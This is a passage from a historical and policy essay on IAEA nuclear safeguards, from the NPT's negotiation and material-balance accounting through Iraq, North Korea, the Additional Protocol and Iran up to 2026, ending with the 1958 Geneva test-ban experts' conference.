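By the time of India's test, the NPT had already changed the safeguards most countries had to accept. In 1958 Ireland had asked the United Nations to act against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly passed Ireland's resolution unanimously in 1961. Negotiations on a treaty began in 1965. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that left only the article on safeguards blank. They needed several more months to fill it in.

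Article III obliges each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" (quoted in the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*). The safeguards must apply to all uranium, thorium and plutonium in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. No IAEA document at the time described a system for doing this. The treaty gave the designers some guidance. Its preamble favours using instruments to monitor the flow of material "at certain strategic points", and Article III forbids safeguards that hamper a country's economic or technological development. The treaty also gave states about eighteen months to conclude their agreements.

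Carlson and colleagues point out that the text's stated aim is to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy, but the safeguards apply only to nuclear material. They think the drafters probably chose the narrower term because material was what the IAEA could verify at the time. If so, existing methods helped shape the mandate, the reverse of what the three-stage claim describes.

Fear played a part in the NPT, though much of it was governments' fear of particular neighbours. The Soviet Union said the treaty's main purpose was to let others monitor West Germany, which was building plants that could produce plutonium and enriched uranium. Some of West Germany's neighbours shared that concern, and some East Asian governments had the same concern about Japan. The treaty would be worth little unless West Germany and Japan joined, so both had considerable power over the design.

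### The Safeguards Committee

The Board set up a Safeguards Committee in April 1970, a month after the NPT came into force, and opened it to every member state. According to Vestergaard (2016), in *The History of the Starting Point*, representatives of about 50 countries took part, and the committee held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971.

*Safeguards* (Ungerer, 1971) gives the view of West Germany's representative in Vienna. Countries with little nuclear industry, many of which had already ratified the NPT, wanted a quick result and would have been content with the existing rules. Countries with a large industry had signed but refused to ratify until they had seen the safeguards. Those outside Euratom insisted on treatment as good as its members received. Governments that had not signed the treaty mostly wanted to avoid paying for it.

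An inspector who walks freely around a reprocessing plant can learn industrial secrets, including how the plant works and how well. Because the NPT exempted the nuclear powers from inspection, West German and Japanese firms would have had to admit inspectors while their American, British and French competitors did not. Britain and the United States offered to place their civil plants under safeguards to reduce the unfairness, but this did not protect the firms' secrets.

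The committee turned the treaty's phrase about strategic points into a rule on access. The agency studies a plant's design and selects the places where it can most easily measure, contain or observe nuclear material. Together these points must give it all the information it needs, and on routine visits inspectors may go only to them and to the plant's records. At a reprocessing plant, these points might include the tank where the operator first measures dissolved fuel, the outlet where purified plutonium leaves, and the plutonium store. Inspectors can then compare what goes in with what comes out without learning much about the chemistry in between. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step.

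Other provisions serve the same purpose. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises for inspectors to examine there. A state can also refuse an individual inspector, though repeated refusals go to the Board.

West Germany, Japan and others also wanted to limit the time inspectors could spend. The committee wrote ceilings into the model agreement, measured in man-days of up to eight hours. Each reactor adds 50 man-days to a state's annual allowance, which the agency can distribute among its reactors. The ceiling for a plant handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium is at least 450 man-days a year and rises with the quantity of material. At a large commercial plant, it is high enough to allow inspectors continuous access. Very small holdings get at most one routine inspection a year.

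Instruments made these limits less of a problem, because a seal or a tamper-proof recorder could stay in the plant after the inspector left. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, doubted that occasional human observation was the most reliable source of evidence and preferred statistical analysis of the flow of material.

The model agreement requires each state to run its own accounting system, and the IAEA checks the results. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission explained that the agency lacked the resources to do the accounting for every plant, and that this would have been too intrusive. He also thought a finding of no diversion had to rest on objective evidence, so the agency kept the right to make its own measurements. Members pay for safeguards through the regular budget, with a limit on the poorest members' contributions.

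Countries that only mined uranium got a further concession. Full accounting procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so the IAEA does not inspect mines and ore-processing plants.

The West European states wanted Euratom to keep its monopoly on inspecting their plants, but the Soviet Union would not accept this, largely because of West Germany. The provision for national accounting systems made a compromise possible, since the IAEA could treat Euratom's system much as it treated a country's own and verify its findings. The two organisations agreed in 1973 on how to combine their inspections, and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons ratified the NPT in 1975. Japan followed in 1976 after making similar arrangements. Fuel supply was another reason to settle because, as Fischer explains, the NPT barred the United States from continuing to fuel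 Belgian, Italian and West German reactors without the safeguards the treaty required.

The Board finished approving the committee's work on 20 April 1971. The resulting model is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. The agency uses it as the basis for each state's agreement, but it is not binding in itself. Peter Kelly, a British delegate, remembered the meetings fondly. He once received a counterpart's draft marked 8.10 in the morning and had his reply, marked 6.35, ready the next day. Imai was less satisfied. He thought delegates sometimes disagreed about what they had just agreed to, and that the paragraphs on how often to inspect might have come out differently with more time.

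Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, criticizes the system on more basic grounds. Governments thought an imperfect inspection system was better than none, so they adopted the kind that the planners of the 1940s had considered and rejected. The comparison is fair, but most countries under INFCIRC/153, unlike the rivals of 1946, had promised not to build bombs and had some interest in proving it. Still, the compromise limited routine inspections to selected points within declared plants. Fischer calls these limits crucial, and they mattered a great deal in Iraq twenty years later.

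### Significant quantities and detection times

INFCIRC/153 states that safeguards aim at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. It does not define how much material is significant or how soon detection must come to be timely. An advisory group of experts supplied those numbers later in the 1970s.

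A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which someone could possibly make one bomb. It allows for material lost in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The detection time depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into something usable in a weapon. The experts assumed that the state might already have a secret plant ready to do this. Carlson and colleagues give the following values.

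| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |
| Depleted uranium or thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 year |

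Nearly 1.9 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4 per cent enrichment contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. A thief would need a truck to move the fuel and then a plant to enrich it further. Eight kilograms of separated plutonium is small enough to fit in a suitcase. Critics consider the eight-kilogram figure too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used about six. The agency may extend some detection times in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement on wider access.

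### From declaration to report

A state first sends the IAEA a report on all its nuclear material under safeguards, within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The agency uses the report to draw up a single inventory for the country. The state also describes each plant, including its capacity, its layout and how the operator measures material, and inspectors visit to check the description. For a new plant, the state must supply these details before any nuclear material arrives, so that the agency can plan its measurements.

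The agency then decides how to divide the plant into material balance areas. A material balance area is part, or sometimes all, of a plant where the operator can measure all the material that enters or leaves and determine how much is inside. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss but need more measurements. For each plant, the agency and the state draw up a document specifying the strategic points and the procedures that inspectors will follow.

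The operator keeps records for each area, listing every batch of material by weight and, where relevant, by isotope. The state reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen, and keeps the underlying records for at least five years. Usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring everything in the area, and the state must report the result within 30 days.

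Routine inspections test whether these figures are true. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own books, count items, weigh containers and measure radiation with portable detectors. They also take small samples for chemical analysis at the IAEA's laboratory or at one of a network of national laboratories. Using several laboratories protects states against a biased result from any single one. To keep the work manageable, inspectors check items chosen at random. If someone had emptied 50 of 1,000 identical containers, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

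The agency normally announces visits a day ahead at the most sensitive plants and a week ahead elsewhere, though it can make some routine inspections without warning. It can also make ad hoc inspections, for example to check the initial declaration. If its information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, possibly at places the state has not declared, but it must consult the state first.

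The agency calls its use of seals and cameras containment and surveillance. Once inspectors have measured the contents of a container, they can seal it. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they can usually accept the earlier measurement. Cameras monitor areas such as spent-fuel ponds, where any removal would involve a crane and a large shielded cask. Reactors suit this approach well because the material stays inside separate fuel assemblies. Spent fuel also gives off a blue Cherenkov glow under water, which lets inspectors check an assembly without lifting it out. In complex plants, the agency often has to share instruments with the operator, so it needs a way to confirm that nobody has altered the readings.

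Inspectors look for anomalies, such as a broken seal, a missing item or a gap in the accounts, and ask the state to explain them. They don't expect to catch a diversion as it happens. The agency tells the state the results of each inspection and, for each material balance area, its conclusion after checking the physical inventory. If a problem remains, the Director General can take it to the Board, which can demand urgent action from the state. If the Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it can report the matter to the Security Council. The agency therefore doesn't have to prove that missing material went into a bomb. Carlson and colleagues stress the same point about the phrase "purposes unknown" in the definition of the safeguards' aim, because a weapons purpose would usually be impossible to prove.

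### The material balance

The central calculation is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 950. According to its books, it should have 350 left. If the physical inventory comes to 345, 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. The figure is negative if the inventory exceeds the book total.

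A result other than zero is normal, because every measurement has an error and some plutonium ends up where it is hard to measure. Powder sticks to equipment, solutions leave traces in pipes, and some plutonium goes out with the waste. A discrepancy is a concern only if it is larger than these causes can explain. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

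*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman, 2005), a critical study by a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a dispute over missing material at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made plutonium fuel. Plutonium dust collected in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle the material, and by 1994 about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for. The operator had installed detectors to measure the dust in place, but their uncertainty of around 15 per cent was too large to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public, and then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it reported that the figure had fallen below 10 kilograms. The plutonium had probably been in the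 boxes all along, but for years the IAEA could not demonstrate this to its own standard, which required an answer within a month.

### Why a large plutonium plant is difficult

Measurement error makes large plants hard to safeguard. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and calculates one material balance at the end. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of throughput, or 80 kilograms, the balance will be too high or too low by more than 80 kilograms in about a third of years, even if no one has taken anything.

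The agency has to choose how large a discrepancy should raise the alarm. If it is willing to accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, the alarm must sit about 1.65 standard deviations above zero, at some 132 kilograms. A real loss of exactly that size would trigger it only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide some of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95 per cent sure of detection, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger. The total is 3.3 standard deviations:

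3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

264 kg ÷ 8 kg = 33 significant quantities

The annual balance cannot reliably detect a smaller loss. If someone removed one significant quantity, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had removed anything. Tolerating more false alarms does not help much. Even if the alarm went off in one out of every five years in which nothing was removed, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would still be about 200 kilograms.

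Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same kind of calculation in 1990 for Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho and got 246 kilograms, Lyman reports. The IAEA had earlier used a formula of this type to set a more modest target than one significant quantity, based on what its measurements could achieve. It later dropped the target. Some people saw this as a move to a stricter standard, but Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number. Even Carlson and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to the agency, say that states and the IAEA wrote special guidelines for large reprocessing plants because accountancy there could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year.

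### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

The example is simplified. It treats all the errors as a single percentage of throughput, assumes they follow a bell curve, and leaves out the stock inside the plant. It also assumes only one balance a year, a number the operator can change.

With monthly balances, about 667 kilograms would pass through between inventories. One per cent of that is 6.7 kilograms, and the smallest loss the agency could reliably detect in a single month falls to about 22 kilograms, a little under three significant quantities. To get down to eight kilograms, the operator would have to strike a balance roughly every eleven days. Operators cannot shut down and clean out a plant that often, so the extra balances depend on estimates of what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, and these estimates add further errors. The industry calls this method near-real-time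 accountancy.

A thief could still take a little each month. How well monthly balances protect against this depends on the kind of measurement error. If the errors vary at random, they partly cancel out over twelve months, leaving a standard deviation of about 23 kilograms for the year and a smallest detectable loss of around 76 kilograms. If they come from a badly calibrated instrument that is wrong in the same direction every month, they add up, and the standard deviation for the year is 80 kilograms again.

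A diverter who could hide a loss in the accounts would still have to get the plutonium past the cameras, seals and radiation detectors used for containment and surveillance, and might have to explain a change in the plant's piping. The agency can therefore have more confidence in a plant than the material balance alone would justify. But cameras and seals do not show how much is missing. If one fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again, and that measurement is itself uncertain.

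A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, accidentally tested near-real-time accountancy. In 2001 officials from the plant's operator and Euratom had described the system there as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of the plant's two measuring tanks later began to leak, and the lost solution contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. According to Lyman, no one noticed for eight months. The operator's safeguards staff found the discrepancy in March 2005, before any of the safety instruments had given a clear warning. The accounts had revealed the loss, but far too slowly to meet a goal of one month. The operator later said that it had not designed the accounting system to follow material so closely.

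NPPP (2016), a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas at Austin, says that specialists have discussed better safeguards methods for decades. It says governments have not adopted them because the industry dislikes intrusive inspections, states worry about their sovereignty, and someone has to pay for them. Delegates to the Safeguards Committee raised all three objections in Vienna in 1970.

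## What did the safeguards miss, and how were they repaired?

In 1991 IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. They had been checking Iraq's declared uranium for years, and some of the secret work had gone on in buildings next to the ones they visited. They had no good way to find out whether Iraq had declared everything.

Specialists call a declaration correct if everything in it is accounted for, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Material accountancy tests only whether a declaration is correct. If a state mines its own uranium and feeds it into an undeclared plant, the accounts for its declared plants will still balance.

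The opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 give the agency the right and the duty to see that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. This covers both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations, but inspectors paid almost no attention to completeness. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written largely at an American national laboratory, attributes this to both the text and the habits that grew up around it. Inspectors had little chance to look beyond the strategic points, because diplomats came to see a special inspection as a confrontational step that required a compelling case. The agency also did not systematically read open sources, perhaps because its staff assumed that some government's intelligence service would find a secret programme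 and tell them. In the year before the Gulf War of 1991, governments were tracking and blocking Iraq's secret purchases of centrifuge equipment but did not tell the agency.

### Iraq

After Iraq's defeat, a Security Council resolution of April 1991 gave inspectors far wider powers than any safeguards agreement did. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Tuwaitha research centre. Inspectors learned that elsewhere on the site Iraqi scientists had secretly separated plutonium, prepared uranium for enrichment and run equipment to enrich it. Iraq had also built or begun larger plants in other parts of the country, including one for developing and making the weapon.

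Iraq enriched uranium partly by electromagnetic separation, a method the Manhattan Project had used. A magnet bends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms, and the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Before the first inspectors left Vienna, they were told to look for centrifuge enrichment at a site called Tarmiya, but the plant there turned out to use electromagnetic separation. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have done much with the same tip a year earlier, because it would have needed stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

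The table lists gaps that Iraq exploited and the later changes meant to close them.

| What Iraq exploited | The rule in 1991 | The later change |
|---|---|---|
| Unvisited buildings at Tuwaitha | Routine access only to strategic points in declared plants | Access to any place on a nuclear site |
| Over 100 tons of home-produced uranium concentrate | No regular reports until uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Reports on mines and concentration plants, with access |
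| Workshops making parts for enrichment machines | No duty to report work without nuclear material | Yearly reports on listed kinds of manufacturing |
| Imported nuclear equipment | Exporters reported only nuclear material | Quarterly reports on exports of listed equipment |
| Large plants still under construction | Design details due up to 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Details due once the state decides to build |

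The last change took effect from 1992 under existing agreements. The others required a new one.

### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from a few dozen damaged fuel elements in a single campaign.

Chemists can tell when plutonium was separated by comparing its americium-241 with its plutonium-241. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about fourteen years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, reaching about 5 atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year and about 16 after three. Plutonium from a single reprocessing campaign should therefore give a single date. The agency's analysis of plutonium samples and of dust wiped from glove boxes indicated several campaigns,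 so North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted.

The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two disguised structures near the reprocessing plant that looked like stores for radioactive waste. The waste would have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made. When the agency's staff showed the images to the Board of Governors, its members were "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues, because the agency had until then avoided using outside information. North Korea said the sites were military and refused access. In early 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused again. When the Board demanded that it comply, North Korea threatened to leave the NPT. The Board then reported North Korea to the Security Council.

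The Security Council could not make North Korea comply either. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plants under IAEA supervision, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught a false declaration without new legal powers, though it probably helped that the suspicious activity was at or beside plants they already visited.

South Africa was a more encouraging case. It joined the NPT in 1991 without mentioning that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Inspectors asked about discrepancies in its inventory and about a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari, hidden under a concrete pad where mechanics serviced vehicles. Their questions contributed to the government's decision to disclose the programme in 1993. The government then let inspectors go wherever they needed to and interview former staff.

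### Programme 93+2 and Committee 24

In February 1992 the Board first reaffirmed the agency's existing right to carry out special inspections and asked states to submit plant designs earlier. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive*, a study of attempts to improve safeguards, describes the next step, a development programme that the Board started in December 1993. It became known as Programme 93+2 because it had two years to produce results, in time for the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT. Agency staff worked out the cost and legal basis of possible measures and tested some in the field.

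In 1995 the IAEA's staff divided their proposals for stronger safeguards into two parts. The second part contained the proposals that they thought required new legal authority. They drafted a model protocol for these, and in June 1996 the Board set up Committee 24, which was open to all members, to negotiate it. According to an American government document published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the committee met 55 times. It finished in April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May.

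This sequence fits the three-stage claim better than the agency's founding did, because governments were alarmed, asked for a design, and specialists produced one. But the alarm was mainly among diplomats and officials, and some of the work predated it. Mayhew notes that delegates at an NPT conference in 1990 had already drafted recommendations on stronger safeguards, though they did not adopt them. Intelligence services had also developed the most powerful new technique, the analysis of dust from surfaces, before inspectors first used it in Iraq.

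Governments accepted the protocol after several concessions. Agency staff had wanted states to report imports of nuclear equipment as well as exports, and to verify some of these shipments. The final text requires regular reports only on exports, with no systematic checks, and its lists leave out equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The five nuclear powers had to show that they would accept at least some of the measures, and signing was voluntary for everyone. By March 2009, 90 NPT members had protocols in force. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the only members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol were Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico.

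### What the Additional Protocol adds

A state with an Additional Protocol describes its whole nuclear industry to the agency, from mines to waste. It reports research that uses no nuclear material, its plans for the next ten years, and every building on each nuclear site. It must also report each year on the scale of listed activities, many of which involve making equipment for enrichment (Goodman and Stern, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, 2023). The agency can compare these reports with each other and with what exporting countries say they have sold. If a country makes centrifuge rotors but declares no enrichment plant, inspectors have a reason to ask questions long before any uranium arrives.

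Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the dust. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer to measure the proportion of uranium-235. Enrichment plants leak such particles, and cleaning up every one is very hard. If a plant is said to enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, a particle enriched to 60 per cent would need explaining. In 1995 the Board accepted sampling wherever inspectors already had access. The protocol extended it to other places, but the Board must still approve the method for sampling across a whole region, for example from air or water.

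Inspectors with questions about a declaration can visit places outside the usual inspection points. The protocol calls this complementary access. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there. A state can screen off commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The agency cannot routinely use these visits to search every declared location.

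If the agency finds no diversion and no sign of undeclared activity in a state with a protocol, it can reduce some inspections of less sensitive material there. Mayhew thinks governments readily accepted this system partly because it might lower costs.

### Did the agency already have the authority?

Lawyers still disagree about how much of this the agency could have done under INFCIRC/153. Laura Rockwood, formerly the agency's chief safeguards lawyer, has taken a broad view of its authority, which has a good deal of support in the text. The agency can hardly meet its duty to safeguard all nuclear material if it may look only at what a state chooses to declare. The agreement also provides for special inspections, a right the Board reaffirmed in 1992 and has used against North Korea.

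*Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, takes the opposite view. It objects that a source Rockwood relies on contains little about what countries other than the United States thought when they negotiated INFCIRC/153. It finds better evidence in the second volume of the Brookhaven history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), which covers Committee 24. That volume reports that delegates hardly debated the question. Governments and agency staff generally preferred to write new authority into a protocol rather than have a long argument that might settle nothing. The volume concludes that the protocol's existence suggests the agency could not impose the same measures without it, "politically, if not also legally".

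Both sides are probably partly right. In any country with a full safeguards agreement, the agency may ask whether a declaration is complete. Without an additional protocol, it has fewer ways to find out, and a special inspection is a slow and public way to settle a small doubt. These limits matter a great deal in Iran, which has never ratified its protocol and stopped applying it in 2021.

### Iran before the strikes of June 2025

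In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and apply the Additional Protocol in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its own commitments. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and removed the cameras and other equipment connected with the deal in June 2022. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency will never be able to reconstruct Iran's production and stock of centrifuges after that.

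The agency still knew a lot about the plants Iran had declared. Inspectors visited two of Iran's three enrichment plants on 10 and 11 June 2025 and the third in late May. The plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges. The agency used Iran's declarations, recent inspections and the plants' past output to estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June. That uranium contained at most 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little more than ten significant quantities.

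The IAEA knew much less about undeclared activity. In May 2025 it reported that Iran had failed to give credible explanations for undeclared material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) links them to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out that the agency had found no evidence of a current secret programme. Iran replied that saboteurs might have contaminated the sites and that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent. Iran is right about the treaty, which sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes.

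On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency it planned to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, and the visit never took place. The United States joined the attacks, which lasted until 24 June.

### Iran after the strikes

The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In November 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said that inspectors had returned to many of the plants the attacks had not hit. The inspectors were working under an arrangement made in Cairo that September. On 20 November the Board demanded detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over. A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February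 2026, and heavy fighting lasted until April.

In the three months before Grossi's latest report, issued on 13 November 2026, inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency could not locate or verify the 440.9 kilograms or some 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". That is a serious finding under the standard in INFCIRC/153, but it does not mean that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that there was no sign of repairs at the bombed sites and that satellites could not replace inspectors, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

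The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but after finding Iran non-compliant, the Board put this off at five successive meetings to give Iran more time. The four Western governments that wanted to end the delay said of the agency's staff, in a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), "They have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same." On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto action in the Security Council. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thought the Security Council was unlikely to take concrete measures.

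Iran argues that it need not accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses its enemies of using the agency's findings as a legal pretext for attacking it. Both wars followed such findings. Grossi insists that no state can ever suspend its safeguards obligations. Even if the law requires inspections, a government has a reason to keep inspectors out if it expects their reports to help someone choose targets.

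The AI policy researcher Brundage discussed the first war in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He argued that the IAEA had good access and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, yet bombs were falling. He concluded that an inspectorate can establish facts, but others must still decide how to respond to a government that breaks the rules or whose lawful conduct frightens its neighbours. Brundage also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure large-scale enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, a point on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed. He favours an inspectorate for AI, but thinks governments would need other agreements alongside it.

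He slightly overstates how settled the facts are, since Iran disputed the findings about the undeclared sites. He also thinks the 2015 deal might have prevented the war if it had survived, which suggests that inspections work better as part of a bargain that both sides want to keep. The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran* reports that Grossi said in late 2025 that they had "considerably" delayed its ability to build a bomb. They also left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's uranium than it had on 12 June.

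### Did the regime slow proliferation?

Rosenthal and colleagues write that no state has made a significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement, which they credit to the strength of the system. Even if the claim is right, it covers only declared material, and Iraq and North Korea both built secret programmes while they belonged to the treaty. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began preparing to use the highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors in a bomb, and the Gulf War may have prevented that diversion.

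The number of nuclear powers is broader but weaker evidence. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be fifteen to twenty-five of them in the 1970s, and there are nine today. But he wasn't making a careful forecast of a world without the treaty, and many of the countries that people worried about may never have wanted a bomb enough to build one.

Comparing NPT members with non-members can make the treaty look more effective than it was, because governments chose whether to join. Of the four countries that never joined, India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and only South Sudan, independent since 2011, does not. North Korea is the only one of about 190 members to have joined without nuclear weapons and later built them. But a country that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, and one that had already given up the idea lost little by signing. South Africa joined after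 it had dismantled its weapons, so the treaty cannot be the only reason it gave them up.

The effects of alliances are also hard to separate from those of the treaty. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection and imported nuclear fuel, and each would have alarmed its neighbours by building a bomb. South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s. The United States, which had troops there and influence over its supply of nuclear technology, pressed it to stop, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. American pressure may explain both the ratification and the end of the programme. But the treaty gave the United States a standard to demand, and inspections let it check compliance, so some of the alliance's effect may have depended on both.

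## How did fear of fallout lead governments to commission a test-ban monitoring system?

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies sent scientists to Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Governments ordered a technical design more directly here than in any other case. Scientists from both sides wrote it together in just over seven weeks, whereas the United States had written the Acheson-Lilienthal plan alone and then presented a version of it to the Soviet Union. Nobody ever built the system designed in Geneva, and the 1996 treaty banning all tests is still not in force.

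### Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, called Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The wind carried the fallout in a direction nobody had predicted, onto the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Von Hippel (2024) writes in *Not just Oppenheimer* that the American government managed to hush up what happened to the islanders, many of whose children later developed thyroid tumours. But it could not hide what happened to the boat, which came home with a severely ill crew and a radioactive catch. One of the crew died, and there was an outcry around the world.

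People far from any test site also had reason to worry. About half the radioactivity from the largest bombs went into the stratosphere and came down slowly over the whole globe. Volunteers in St. Louis later collected 320,000 baby teeth and found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90, which the body absorbs much as it does calcium. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies gathered 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric tests. Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote the hydrogen bomb, answered that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

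Concern about fallout also led weapon designers to try testing underground. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground test that kept all its debris in the ground. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Underground testing largely prevented fallout, but it made a ban much harder to police. With no debris to collect, other countries could detect such a test only by the shaking of the ground.

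### The question for the experts

The superpowers were still having much the same argument as in 1946. The Soviet Union wanted to ban tests first, and the United States wanted a control system first. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a long series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one.

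President Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick but proposed a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that a test ban was a political matter that experts could not settle. Eisenhower wrote back on 28 April that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev gave way in May. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the two governments understood this sentence differently: the Soviets thought the talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought they would show whether a treaty was possible.

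The meeting, which became known as the Conference of Experts, was meant to find out whether countries could detect secret tests if they ever agreed to stop testing. The experts had a mandate to design a control system, but nobody yet had one to build it or to stop testing. The governments asked for the engineering while they were still arguing about the policy, which is not quite the order in the three-stage claim.

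### The Geneva system

Experts from eight countries met from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed that microphones could pick up explosions in the air, that underwater instruments could hear small explosions across 10,000 kilometres of ocean, and that ground stations and aircraft could collect debris. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, Scoville says the Soviet delegates resisted the use of aircraft for weeks, evidently because they feared spying. They then accepted flights by the host country's planes with foreign observers on board.

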